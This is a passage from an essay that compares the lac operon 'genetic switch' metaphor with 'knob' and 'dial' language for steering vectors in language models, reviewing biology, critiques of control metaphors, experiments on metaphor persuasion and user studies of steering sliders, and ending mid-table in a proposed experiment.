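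4. Allolactose inhibits LacI, so the cell copies the genes more often and makes more permease and β-galactosidase.
5. The additional permease brings in more lactose, which leads to more allolactose and still more permease.

The last two steps form a positive feedback loop, which can take a cell from almost no expression to full expression. The operon stays largely inactive while the cell has glucose, a more convenient food, as *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* explains.

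"Switch" fits best when researchers replace lactose with an artificial inducer such as IPTG or TMG. These chemicals also inhibit LacI, but the cell can't digest them. In the 1950s, Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found what they called a maintenance concentration. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* reproduced the effect with TMG. At this concentration, cells already on have enough permease to accumulate the inducer and stay on, while cells that are off have none and stay off. So two cells with the same genes in the same liquid can be in different states because of their histories.

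*Direct measurements of IPTG enable analysis of the induction behavior* recounts that mutants without permease don't have two stable states. The switch is thus a property of the whole loop, not of a single gene or of LacI alone. The word "switch" describes what the loop does but not how it does it. Nerlich (2019) notes a wider pattern of this kind in *Encounters between life and language*. Molecular biology drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, but its most popular metaphors came from codes, books and machines, and these made it harder to talk about change and flexibility.

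### Where the lac operon stops behaving like a switch

A population of cells can look as if it has a dial even when each cell has only an on/off switch. *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* warns biotechnologists that adding more inducer may increase the number of cells that are on without changing how much protein each of them makes. Suppose a cell makes 1,000 units of protein when on and none when off. If a higher dose raises the share of cells that are on from 20% to 60%, the average per cell rises from 200 units to 600, although no cell makes either amount.

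Cells can also drop out of the on state. According to *Waddington's Landscapes in the Bacterial World*, when induced cells are transferred to a low concentration of the inducer IPTG, only some stay on. If the inducer level inside a cell drops, for instance after the cell divides, the cell makes less permease, so it takes in less inducer and moves towards the off state.

*Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* (Julou, Zweifel and colleagues, 2020) reports a different result again with real lactose. The researchers filmed 1,633 cells while replacing their glucose with lactose. All the cells stopped growing. About 30% turned on the operon within 50 minutes, while the other 70% took between one and three hours. Almost every cell eventually turned it on, so the experiment showed two response times and no lasting off state.

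Fast and slow cells differed by about one molecule. A cell that happened to contain even a single copy of the operon's proteins could start the feedback loop, while a cell with none couldn't detect the lactose until LacI fell off for long enough by chance. Julou and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the cells' starting state. Adding a trace of IPTG, too little to turn the operon on, made fast cells 2.4 times as common. When the cells had about five times the usual amount of LacI, nearly all were slow.

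Past conditions affected the cells for a surprisingly long time. After cells had adapted to lactose, the researchers returned them to glucose, where they stopped making the proteins and divided the existing ones among their descendants. Up to 12 hours later, nearly all the descendants still responded quickly to lactose. The effect took about 20 hours to wear off, or 16 divisions, which is enough halvings to reduce about 65,000 molecules to one.

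The operon also has more than one input. When glucose runs out, the cell makes more of a signalling molecule called cAMP, which makes the genes easier to copy. *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* reports measurements of the operon's activity under 88 combinations of cAMP and IPTG. A few small mutations produced versions that were highly active when either chemical was present, and others that were highly active mainly when both were. *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* found that the operon's regulation also depends on a strain's other genes, and that how closely strains are related doesn't explain the differences between them.

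Finally, The Scientist's *The lac Operon* describes the textbook version of the mechanism as an oversimplification. LacI can also bind to more distant sites and bend the DNA into a loop that brings them to the main site, which makes the repression tighter. Biologists still call it a switch, and for many purposes the word works. A reader would correctly expect cells to tend to be either on or off, but couldn't tell from the word how long they will take to switch, which combinations of chemicals will turn them on, or that a trace of leftover protein will still affect them hours later.

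### What the critics object to

Most critics of biology's control metaphors accept that the metaphors were useful, and few start by criticizing the word "switch". The developmental biologist H. F. Nijhout objected to the broader claim that genes "control" development. In *Metaphors and the role of genes in development* (Nijhout, 1990), he granted that the phrase has "an admirable sharpness and punch" but argued that, taken literally, it gives a highly distorted picture. He preferred to say that genes supply materials for development and sometimes act as catalysts whose effect depends on context.

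The lac operon partly supports Nijhout. LacI responds to a sugar from outside the cell, and what happens next depends on proteins already there. But changing the amount of LacI alone made nearly all of Julou and colleagues' cells slow, and a scientist who can do that has good reason to speak of control. Nijhout went further and held that regulatory genes are ultimately no different from others, since they merely help deliver materials at the right time and place. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, who was sympathetic to his criticism, thought his proposal might be extreme.

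Keller (1993), in *Rethinking the Meaning of Genetic Determinism*, criticised an older way of talking about genes that she called the discourse of gene action. In the 1920s, American geneticists spoke of genes as acting and causing traits, although they didn't know what genes were or how they worked. In 1932 Alfred Sturtevant restated the central question of embryology, how an egg develops into a complex organism, as "How do genes produce their effects?" The new question was much easier to study because researchers could investigate it in single-celled organisms. It led to major discoveries, including that genes provide for the making of enzymes, but it drew attention away from the rest of the egg, which also shapes the embryo.

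Keller's best evidence concerns fruit flies in which a mutation in the mother disrupts her offspring's development. Geneticists had been collecting such mutants since early in the twentieth century. The most important instrument for studying them had existed since the 1930s, and researchers had largely overcome the other technical obstacles by the early 1950s. Yet the experiments that established the importance of the egg's structure began only in the 1970s. Keller concludes that geneticists had lacked the motivation because they regarded the material outside the nucleus as passive.

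This is much stronger evidence than a collection of quotations because it identifies work that scientists could have done and didn't. But it doesn't isolate the effect of language. The experiments were laborious, and Keller herself lists other influences, including competition between disciplines, rivalry between American and German biologists, and old ideas about active males and passive females. She also says that words affect research only through the people who use them.

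In a later paper, *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, Keller (2015) showed how a term can shift between a precise meaning and a vague one. "Genetic code" properly refers to the rules by which cells translate a DNA sequence into a protein, but people also use it to mean a full plan of the organism contained in DNA. Biologists had cracked the code only in the precise sense, but the shared term made it seem that they had also explained how proteins come together to form an organism.

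The word "gene" caused similar trouble. Many biologists treated the genome, all of an organism's DNA, as just a collection of genes that provide templates for proteins, and some called the rest junk. In 1991 the cancer researcher Robert Weinberg called this other DNA a "vast genetic desert" unlikely to contain much of value. Keller says that for decades medical geneticists treated mutations there mainly as markers for nearby genes and ignored the possibility that they affected regulation. Later research found that some of this DNA helps regulate genes, though researchers still dispute how much of it has a function. Keller suggests thinking of the genome as a reactive system that responds to its surroundings.

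In *Why Machine-Information Metaphors are Bad for Science and Science Education*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2010) criticise the metaphors of blueprints, programs and machines. A computer program written by people often fails if one instruction is missing, whereas an organism can usually cope with the loss of a component. A blueprint corresponds part by part to the finished building, but they also argue that few traits correspond neatly to particular genes, because each cell responds to signals from its neighbours and from outside.

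They contrast organisms with machines too sharply, since engineers build backup parts into aircraft, and the lac operon loses its two stable states without permease. They concede that bacteria come closer than complex organisms to the simple correspondence. Their claim about consequences is less well supported than their biology. They write that blueprint rhetoric helped sell the Human Genome Project, which cost about $4.2 billion in 2009 dollars, to the American public. That may be true, but they don't show that support would have been lower if the project's advocates had used other words.

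In *We are not machines*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that bacterial genes typically have switches that other molecules turn on and off, but says that this isn't the norm in humans. A human regulatory protein can affect several genes, and its effect on the same gene can differ between cell types. Large, loose groups of molecules do much of the regulating, and how a cell packages its DNA also matters.

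Ball compares this to the "knobs and dials" of old electrical circuits to convey how messy and imprecise it is. Goodfire's chief executive used the same words to suggest that engineers could adjust a model as they wish. One reader may picture an untidy panel whose parts all affect one another, while another may picture a well-made hi-fi, so it is hard to know what expectations the words create without asking readers.

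The criticism closest to AI policy comes from Eleonore Pauwels, in Nature (2013). She and the philosopher of science Andrea Loettgers reviewed more than 1,000 articles on synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells. They also examined interviews with researchers, four years of US press coverage, policy reports, congressional hearings and meetings of a bioethics commission. They found that metaphors were essential both to the research and to explaining it, but could mislead the public and even scientists.

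Pauwels says that talk of switching genes on and off works up to a point. A light depends only on the flow of electricity, whereas a gene's activity depends on many things whose separate effects are hard to determine. Scientists who use the metaphor among themselves often know this and even point it out. Problems tend to start when scientists use such metaphors outside the laboratory. At a congressional hearing in 2010, the synthetic biologist Jay Keasling compared building with biological components to assembling a computer from a hard drive, a sound card and other standard parts. Pauwels thinks such statements give policymakers the impression that scientists can already make reliable, controllable living systems.

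Her review is good evidence of what scientists said to policymakers. It didn't measure what the policymakers believed before or afterwards, so any effect on them is an inference, though a reasonable one. They also heard objections. The molecular biologist Bonnie Bassler told a presidential commission that a well-known paper wrongly described its result as the "creation" of a bacterial cell, because the researchers had cloned one.

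### The case for the switch

Andrew Reynolds, a philosopher who studies metaphors in biology, calls metaphors and analogies engines of scientific progress. In *Master your metaphors* (Reynolds, 2022), he says that research is driven by the effort to settle what Mary Hesse called neutral analogies, the likenesses not yet confirmed or ruled out. The history of the repressor fits this description well. If something switches genes off, it must be made of some substance and have a way of finding the right genes, and Ptashne, Gilbert and their colleagues went looking for it.

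Switch metaphors can be tested, although Ball argues that scientists have tools for testing theories but not metaphors. If the lac operon is a switch in the strict sense, cells with different histories should behave differently under the same conditions, and the difference should vanish when researchers break the feedback loop. Experiments with artificial inducers confirmed both predictions. Gardner, Cantor and Collins could also calculate when their circuit would have two stable states. There is no obvious test this sharp for whether the genome is a blueprint. The criticisms by Nijhout, Keller, and Pigliucci and Boudry mostly concern vaguer metaphors like this one, so they apply less strongly to a switch that someone has defined and measured.

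For specialists, "switch" may hardly be a metaphor any more. *molecular switches turn genes on and off*, a post by the former science teacher Keith, quotes a popular book by the biologist Neil Shubin in which switches sit next to genes and respond to a hormone. Keith suggests that most such terms are now dead metaphors in the field, like the "leg" of a chair in everyday speech. A biologist who reads "genetic switch" may therefore think of operators and repressors without picturing a wall switch. Keller sees a danger in this, because an unnoticed metaphor can still influence which questions seem natural. Keith and Keller could both be right, since familiarity may protect specialists from mistakes about how a particular gene works without prompting them to ask what the whole approach leaves out.

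Scientists can use the language of control and still pay attention to context. The geneticist Barbara McClintock wrote of "controlling systems" in maize and by 1951 had suggested that they help organisms respond to changes in their environment. She was so interested in Jacob and Monod's work that she translated one of their papers into English, as *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* recounts.

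Replacing a metaphor is also difficult. Some biologists have compared DNA to a recipe, which has the advantage that no single ingredient corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake. But Pigliucci and Boudry point out that a recipe describes the result in advance and that a cake has no organs. They found no replacement they could recommend and would prefer to drop the machine metaphors altogether. Since they doubt this will happen, they suggest that teachers present two metaphors together and explain where each fails.

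Larson (2009), in *Optimizing friction between alternative genomic metaphors*, similarly recommends using several metaphors, though not so many that research loses its direction. He also cites Celeste Condit, whose studies of "blueprint" wording led her to warn against overstating how much metaphors shape what people believe. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues that the dispute over whether living things are machines rests partly on the mistaken belief that a formal model can capture everything about a system. On that view, someone can use a model of a switch where it works without concluding that the cell is only a collection of switches.

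### How steering resembles gene regulation

A cell's own molecules turn on its lac operon in response to food, whereas a researcher supplies a steering vector and decides when and how strongly to apply it. The vector's closest counterpart in the lac experiments is therefore IPTG, whose concentration researchers choose as precisely as they choose the steering strength. In both cases, the effect depends on machinery that the researchers didn't design for the purpose.

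In both biology and steering, a single intervention often has many effects. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits, and a regulatory protein can also affect many genes. In Anthropic's tests, steering with a feature about abortion also changed answers about immigration. The causes may be different, since a protein can attach to many places on the DNA, while a steering vector may overlap with other features. In either case, a label that mentions only one effect gives the user an incomplete description.

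The effects of both kinds of intervention also depend on context. Ball describes a protein that affects the same gene differently in different cells, and Braun found that one vector can shift a model's behavior in the intended direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others. An average can hide this variation in both fields.

In the lac research, cells' different response times looked random until Julou and colleagues traced them to whether a cell already contained one of the necessary proteins. Some of the variation in steering may have equally simple causes. For example, Braun found that a steering vector works less reliably when the examples used to build it point in different directions.

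Like organisms, neural networks can often compensate for the loss of a component. A classifier worked about as well without OpenAI's sentiment neuron, because the neuron contributed little that the others didn't. But a trained model whose weights no longer change can compensate only through connections it already has, while a model still in training can develop new ones, as in Goodfire's example of pirate speech. A cell is somewhere between the two, because it can respond over minutes or hours by making different proteins without any change to its DNA.

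Unlike the toggle switch, however, which stays in its new state after the chemical has gone, steering stops when its strength returns to zero. Its effect can persist only through the earlier replies in the conversation, which may act much as leftover permease does in a cell. Researchers could test how long this influence lasts by steering the first few replies, stopping, and measuring the replies that follow. People use "switch" for both, but in the strict sense the word describes some bacterial circuits well and ordinary steering poorly.

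### What AI researchers can do that biologists can't

Researchers with a model's weights can read every activation at every layer, while biologists have to work much harder for a single measurement. Julou and colleagues attached a fluorescent marker to β-galactosidase, but the cells' natural glow varied by the equivalent of about 20 marked molecules, and fast and slow cells differed by only about five. They needed two more methods to establish that the threshold was close to one molecule.

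By the early 2000s, biologists could read the sequence of the human genome, but Ball argues that this alone told them little about how the genome works. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They can record every number in a model but may still mislabel groups of them.

A more important advantage is exact repetition. A researcher can run a model on a prompt without steering, then run it again with the same prompt, the same random choices and one added vector. Apart from tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic, any change in the answer is due to the vector. Biologists cannot return a cell to its earlier state and expose it to lactose again without the IPTG, so they have to compare groups of cells that may differ in unnoticed ways, such as the presence of one protein molecule. Because AI researchers can easily test a claim about a control on thousands of prompts, they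 have less excuse than biologists for leaving a metaphor untested. The tests still cover only the kinds of prompts that someone thought to include.

Developers can also retrain a model, which could make a control metaphor more accurate over time. In Reynolds's biological example, calling a cell a factory was a metaphor until scientists engineered bacteria to produce human insulin, after which some cells really were factories. The toggle switch made "genetic switch" more literal in the same way. Guide Labs is attempting something similar with Steerling-8B, its model built around labelled concepts.

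Training can also undo this kind of progress. A vector that worked in one version of a model may work differently after an update, so developers have to test it again. The same problem arises more slowly in biology. A few mutations were enough to change how the lac operon combined its inputs, and natural strains differ too. But AI companies release new models every few months, which is more often than a biotechnology company usually replaces its bacteria with a substantially different organism.

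### Which criticisms carry over

Keller's point about sliding between two meanings applies almost unchanged to steering. "Honesty feature" can mean a direction that is active on texts about honesty, a direction that makes the model's answers sound more honest, or the mechanism that determines whether the model is honest. Evidence for one meaning can seem to support the others because they share a name. Kocielnik and colleagues found a gap between such meanings with their vectors for risk-taking.

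Nijhout's criticism applies only partly to steering. It is a good objection to saying that a deception feature controls whether a model deceives, since the feature's effect depends on the rest of the network. But it hardly applies when a researcher claims only to have a way of changing behaviour, such as a vector that reduced false answers on a particular test.

Some of the arguments against machine metaphors in biology don't apply to language models. Pigliucci and Boudry worry that comparing cells to machines helps creationists, who conclude that cells must have had a designer. Language models do have designers, and they run on machines. But the developers didn't write a model's weights by hand, and someone who knows that people built the model may wrongly assume that they also built its knobs and know what each one does.

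A critic could use Keller's historical argument to test whether control metaphors have distorted AI research. The critic would need to find an equivalent of the fruit-fly experiments, an important study that researchers could have done but neglected because their way of talking made it seem pointless. Showing only that researchers talk about knobs and also work on steering would not be enough.

Pauwels's criticism fits the difference between technical and popular writing about steering, so her worry is plausible for AI. But as in biology, the written record doesn't measure what readers believe.

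The history of the lac operon is also a reason for caution about scale. Repressors and feedback loops do occur in complex organisms, but the simple on/off picture that worked in bacteria turned out to be a poor guide to most human genes, despite Monod's remark that what is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant. Similarly, much of the detailed evidence on steering comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and from concepts that are easy to recognise, such as coffee or refusal. A control that works well in those cases may not work as well for deception in the much larger models that companies now sell.

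## Experiments on people: do metaphors and sliders change beliefs about control?

Pauwels's review couldn't show what policymakers believed after hearing scientists' metaphors. Measuring a change in belief requires experiments. Psychologists have run such experiments on metaphors for crime, and a few researchers have begun to study how people think about AI and how they use steering tools.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

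In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) ran five experiments about Addison, an invented city with rising crime. In the first, 485 students read a short report that described crime either as a wild beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and social reform, such as improving schools.

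The later experiments used adults recruited online and changed one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Outcome | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In several phrases | Proposed enforcement | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | As one word in the opening sentence | Proposed enforcement | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a separate task before the report | Proposed enforcement | 64% | 65% |
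| 4 | As one word in the opening sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | As one word in the last sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 31% | 36% |

A single word was therefore enough to shift people's answers, at least when it came early. The size of the shift is uncertain. In the second experiment, with 253 participants, the published counts give a difference of 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 29.

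The third experiment tested whether the words worked by simple association. Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that said only that crime was "ravaging" Addison. The two groups proposed much the same measures, so the words affect people's proposals only when they think of crime as a beast or a virus. This fits Gentner's account of analogy, in which people carry relations from one domain to another.

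When the metaphor came at the end, it had no detectable effect on what people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that an early metaphor shapes how people take in the information that follows. If the steering metaphor works the same way, a control word in a headline matters more than one in the final paragraph, and readers who have already pictured a dial may interpret a limitation with that picture in mind.

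Few participants noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor, and most named the crime figures. The share naming the metaphor was 7% in the second experiment and 15% in the fourth. Researchers therefore can't find out whether the word "knob" affects people just by asking them.

The design has a weakness that matters for applying it to AI. Comparing a beast with a virus shows that the two metaphors differ in effect, but not how far either one moves people from where a plain description would leave them. The third experiment allows a rough estimate, because its report contained neither metaphor. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also asked what police officers in Addison were for, since "hire more police" can mean punishing criminals or deterring crime. They then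 re-sorted those answers. After the re-sorting, 59% of people who read about a beast supported enforcement, compared with 37% of those who read about a virus and about 50% of those who read neither metaphor. The two experiments used different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that each metaphor moved opinion by roughly 9 to 14 points, well below the 22-point difference between them. Comparing "dial" with a plain account of steering would probably also show a smaller effect than comparing two opposed metaphors.

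Crime also differs from steering in that most adults already have opinions about it, while few have any about the inside of a language model. A metaphor might therefore influence beliefs about steering more, because readers have little else to go on. It might also influence their policy preferences less, because they don't see which policies follow from it, but the crime experiments can't settle either question.

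### Later tests and the average effect

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when participants chose from a list of measures instead of thinking of their own. The effect did not appear in four experiments by other researchers, described in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). These experiments added a version of the report without a metaphor and, in some cases, asked people for their preferences before they read anything, neither of which the original study had done.

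In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that overall opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier work. They still found that the metaphors influenced people, but stressed that researchers need up-to-date measurements of what people think without the metaphors. If nearly everyone already favours one answer, a metaphor that supports it can sway few people towards it. The warning applies even more to AI, where a question that divided people evenly in 2024 may not do so in 2026.

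Because researchers disagree about Addison, the average effect of metaphors across many studies is a better guide than any one experiment. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. On average, metaphors were more persuasive than literal wording, but the effects were small and varied widely. Some metaphors had no effect, and some made a text less persuasive.

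Ahrens and colleagues added three experiments, with 331, 301 and 608 participants. In the first, people read an invented newspaper article in favour of sending United Nations troops to stop a conflict. In different versions, a whole region would be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresh metaphor) or "involved" in it (literal wording). On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with sending troops was 5.65 with the familiar metaphors, 5.36 with the fresh ones and 5.27 with the literal wording. People found the article clearer and better written with the fresh metaphors than with the literal wording, and those who thought so judged the policy more favourably. This indirect effect did not appear in the other two experiments, which used a shorter article.

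Earlier research that Ahrens and colleagues review suggests that familiar metaphors can make a difficult subject easier to understand. For example, telling people that an e-reader can hold a library of books is clearer than giving its storage in gigabytes. "Dial" and "knob" are also familiar metaphors, which makes control metaphors hard to test. If one group reads that researchers turned a dial and the other reads that they added a scaled vector to an intermediate activation, the first group may express more confidence simply because it understood the sentence.

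A metaphor can also affect people by leaving something out. *The war on prevention* (2015) reports experiments in which very small changes of wording made a message about cancer describe it as an enemy. The enemy version weakened some people's intentions to protect themselves. Preventing cancer partly means giving up harmful habits, and people don't associate holding back with fighting. A dial might similarly make people think of adjusting a model, but not of checking what else has changed or of keeping the model out of use.

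### Genes, switches and willpower

The philosopher Griffiths (2017) cites a nationally representative US survey in which 76% of adults accepted the false statement that single genes directly control specific human behaviours. This belief fits the metaphors that Nijhout and Keller criticised, but the survey can't show where it came from. People could have got it from those metaphors, from school lessons on inherited traits, or from news about a "gene for" some disease.

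Readers don't always understand a metaphor the way its critics fear. The usual example is "blueprint," which seems to mean that genes fix a person's future. When researchers gave 137 college students news articles about genetics and asked what the word meant, the most common interpretations were non-deterministic, with genes having partial effects that make an outcome more or less likely. Only a small minority of the students drew discriminatory conclusions. College students may know more about genetics than most readers, but the result is a reason not to infer readers' beliefs from the wording of articles.

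The warning most relevant to steering is about switch metaphors. In *More to Genes Than That*, Erard, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2010) looked for ways to explain epigenetics, the study of how influences from outside a cell change what its genes do. The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that researches how to explain social and scientific issues, published their report. Some scientists compare gene expression to a light that a person's environment turns on or off. The researchers advised against this comparison, even though people find it easy to think with. They predicted that people would soon bring up willpower and say that everyone can flip their own switches and is to blame if they don't.

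The prediction concerns the kind of mistake at issue in AI, where a word for a mechanism makes people overestimate someone's control over it. Erard and colleagues based the prediction on earlier interviews, in which Americans often explained differences between people by willpower. They did not test it by giving people the light-switch explanation.

Their survey of about 2,000 people compared seven other metaphors by how well people understood them, how well people applied them and how fitting people found them. The two best described a signature that the environment leaves on genes and a memory that genes have of the environment. All seven did fairly well, and the top two scored significantly higher than the worst metaphor but not the others. The survey didn't measure how much control people thought they had over their genes.

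The researchers then tested how well 36 people passed on the two winners. In each trial, one pair learned the explanation and taught it to a second pair, who taught it to a third. People mostly remembered the names, but the meanings changed. Some thought that a "mark" on a gene altered the gene itself, and others confused genetic memory with memories in the brain. In one trial, members of the first pair corrected people who had confused the two kinds of memory, but those people kept using the wrong sense. When someone raised the idea that willpower decides how people turn out, the signature metaphor didn't help to counter it. Anthropic's announcement of Golden Gate Claude also reached many people through retellings, and a limitation stated in the original is of little use to readers who see only the metaphor.

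The light-switch warning also suggests that a reader who thinks a company can switch off deception might trust the company more, but might also blame it more when its model deceives someone. Critics of control metaphors in AI rarely discuss this possibility. The mistaken belief could weaken or strengthen support for regulation, so an experiment would have to measure both trust and blame.

### Metaphors for AI

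In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI, without suggesting any. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that an AI had probably written, they had about 11,800 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others included a child, a genie, a mirror and a thief.

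None of the 20 groups consisted of controls such as knobs, dials or switches. But the question was how AI works, not how people change it. Someone who compares AI to a car engine could still believe that engineers adjust it with dials. The result shows only that people do not think of control devices first.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, experience with AI tools and the date of the survey explained about 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed, such as warmth and competence, raised this to 21%. But the participants chose their own metaphors, so some may have called AI a thief because they already distrusted it. Trust is also different from a belief in control, since a person can trust a system because they think it doesn't need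 to be controlled.

Over the year, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34%, with more people comparing it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant and fewer to a computer. Control metaphors may therefore conflict with how people increasingly describe AI. People don't normally think of a friend as having adjustable controls, so a newspaper reader who sees the phrase "honesty dial" may find it surprising enough to remember or too strange to take literally.

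FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to an experiment on control metaphors, because its researchers assigned the messages at random. In three online surveys with 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023, most participants read a short text about AI and bias, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with a series of statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared those of each message's readers with those of the control group.

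| Message | Statement | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes bias and the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

The changes are small and in the intended direction, but they can't be attributed to the metaphors because the control group didn't read the same information in plain words. The effect of "amplify" is therefore mixed with the effect of learning that AI can be biased at all. For example, most of the gain from the echo messages came when the text added that a few people hold most of the power, a claim about society that doesn't depend on the echo metaphor. Two texts without a central metaphor, about the people who choose the data and design the systems, lowered agreement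 that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%. Plain explanations can evidently change beliefs by similar amounts, though on a different question.

In the last survey, the basic echo and amplifier messages were almost the same text with different verbs. Directly comparing the groups that read them would have isolated the effect of the wording, as the crime experiments did. The published charts instead compare the groups that read a message with the group that read nothing.

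Participants in the surveys also rated how confident they were that companies could reduce bias in AI, and how realistic it was to think that the government or society could. A control metaphor might change beliefs like these, but the published results don't include the answers.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, suggests saying that AI "turns up the volume" on bias. In this phrase AI operates the volume control and needs restraining, whereas a researcher operates an honesty dial, so mentioning a knob doesn't necessarily suggest that people are in charge. The researchers tried a similar phrase about volume in their early interviews, but the amplifier texts in the surveys didn't contain it, so the surveys measured the effects of slightly different wording.

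### People who are given sliders

A person who moves a slider and watches the text change has better evidence than someone who only reads about a dial. But they may still wrongly conclude, for example, that the slider will work equally well on the next text.

Users can perceive the effects of steering. *From Attribution to Action*, the study of steering as a tool for finding faults in a model, summarises an experiment by Diallo and colleagues. The researchers steered a model towards six emotions at eight strengths, and 190 people rated the texts it wrote. Steering intensified the target emotion, clearly so for five of the six, but beyond a certain strength it made the texts less coherent. The ratings are good evidence of what the readers saw, but the researchers didn't ask how much control the readers thought steering gave.

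The developers of *DimSteer*, the writing tool with steering sliders, did ask their 16 participants about control. The participants revised the same five kinds of text both by typing instructions to the model and by moving sliders, and half started with each method. For every text, the program offered up to three sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Urgency". It found these sliders by having the model write 30 versions of the text and looking for the main ways the model's activations differed between versions.

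| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median rating of own success, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Chose this method as giving more control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders made the work much easier, but didn't clearly make people feel more in control. Those who preferred typing valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted. Sliders can only offer changes that a person or program has defined in advance. But 15 of the 16 people said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered.

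With so few people, the even split on control is weak evidence. If 9 of 16 choose the sliders, the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The researchers also told people not to type instructions while using the sliders, although the full program allows both. This restriction probably reduced the sense of control the sliders gave.

Thirteen of the 16 participants checked the sliders' changes word by word, but 11 did the same when they typed instructions, so most of the checking may be what careful writers do anyway rather than a sign of distrust. Their ratings are better evidence of caution. They gave a median of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described.

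The developers express caution about "semantic knobs" in their paper, but the study doesn't test whether that wording affects users. The interface reflects the same caution by showing sample texts from both ends of each slider, highlighting changes and letting users reset everything. No group used the sliders without these aids, so the study can't show whether the aids prevented overconfidence.

*From Attribution to Action* reveals more about how people reason when a control works. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering, looked for the causes of two faults in a model that matches images with words. In one task, text written on a picture misled the model about what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model choose a lower-status job. Participants first saw only which features had contributed to the wrong answer,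 then got a slider to change the features.

At first, the two people who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Once participants had the slider, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to it. A test is a better basis for trust than plausibility, but the slider fixed both faults for everyone, in about two attempts on average. Because participants never saw it fail, the sessions couldn't show whether they would have noticed a failure. A working slider can also hide a gap in someone's understanding. One person fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

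The participants were nevertheless fairly cautious. Seven of the eight named at least one risk when the interviewers asked. Three worried that changing one feature might disturb others, and three pointed out that correcting a single picture gives little evidence about the rest. One of them suggested a score showing how each change affected the whole model, so that users could decide whether a local repair was worth any harm it did elsewhere in the model. Another said the method would be too uncertain for medical use without further testing.

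The experts made these judgments in a session of about 40 minutes, and all of them received the slider after seeing the explanations, so some of the change in their reasoning may have come from growing familiarity with the task. Their caution is a good sign for the use of steering inside laboratories, but it is little evidence about the public, who have neither the training to suspect side effects nor a slider to find them with.

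### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares "knob" or "dial" with neutral wording for steering. Such an experiment would need a one-word change like the one in the crime studies, a text about AI, and measurements of what a steered model actually does, all of which already exist separately.

All participants would read about the same steering vector, which researchers had already tested on thousands of questions. They could first read that researchers can make a model's answers more candid by altering its internal calculations, and the next sentence would vary.

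| Group | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | This works by addition, and the researchers choose how much to add. |
| Dial | This works like a dial, and the researchers choose how far to turn it. |
| Dose | This works like a dose, and the researchers choose how much to give. |

The plain sentence is as short and easy to read as the others, which reduces the risk of confusing the effect of a metaphor with the effect of better understanding. Including "dose" would show whether a metaphor that suggests side effects makes people more cautious than a plain description does.

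Half of each group would also read an accurate account of the limits. For a vector like those in Braun's study, they could read that steering had the intended effect on two-thirds of the test questions and the opposite effect on the rest, and that it sometimes changed answers on other subjects. The other half would read an equally long passage on a neutral topic, such as where the researchers work. This makes six groups. The account of limits is included because journalists and companies need to know whether to avoid the word "dial" or whether adding the facts is enough.

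The main outcome should be a prediction that researchers can check, such as on how many of 100 new questions the vector would make the answer more candid. Participants could also predict whether the vector has other properties of a good control: whether doubling the strength would double the effect, whether it would also work on medical questions, and whether it would change anything besides candour. Since the researchers know the true answers, they can measure overconfidence directly, without having to decide how much confidence is too much.

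Suppose the correct number is 67 and the plain and dial groups give these average estimates, which are invented for illustration.

| Group | Estimate without limits | Estimate with limits |
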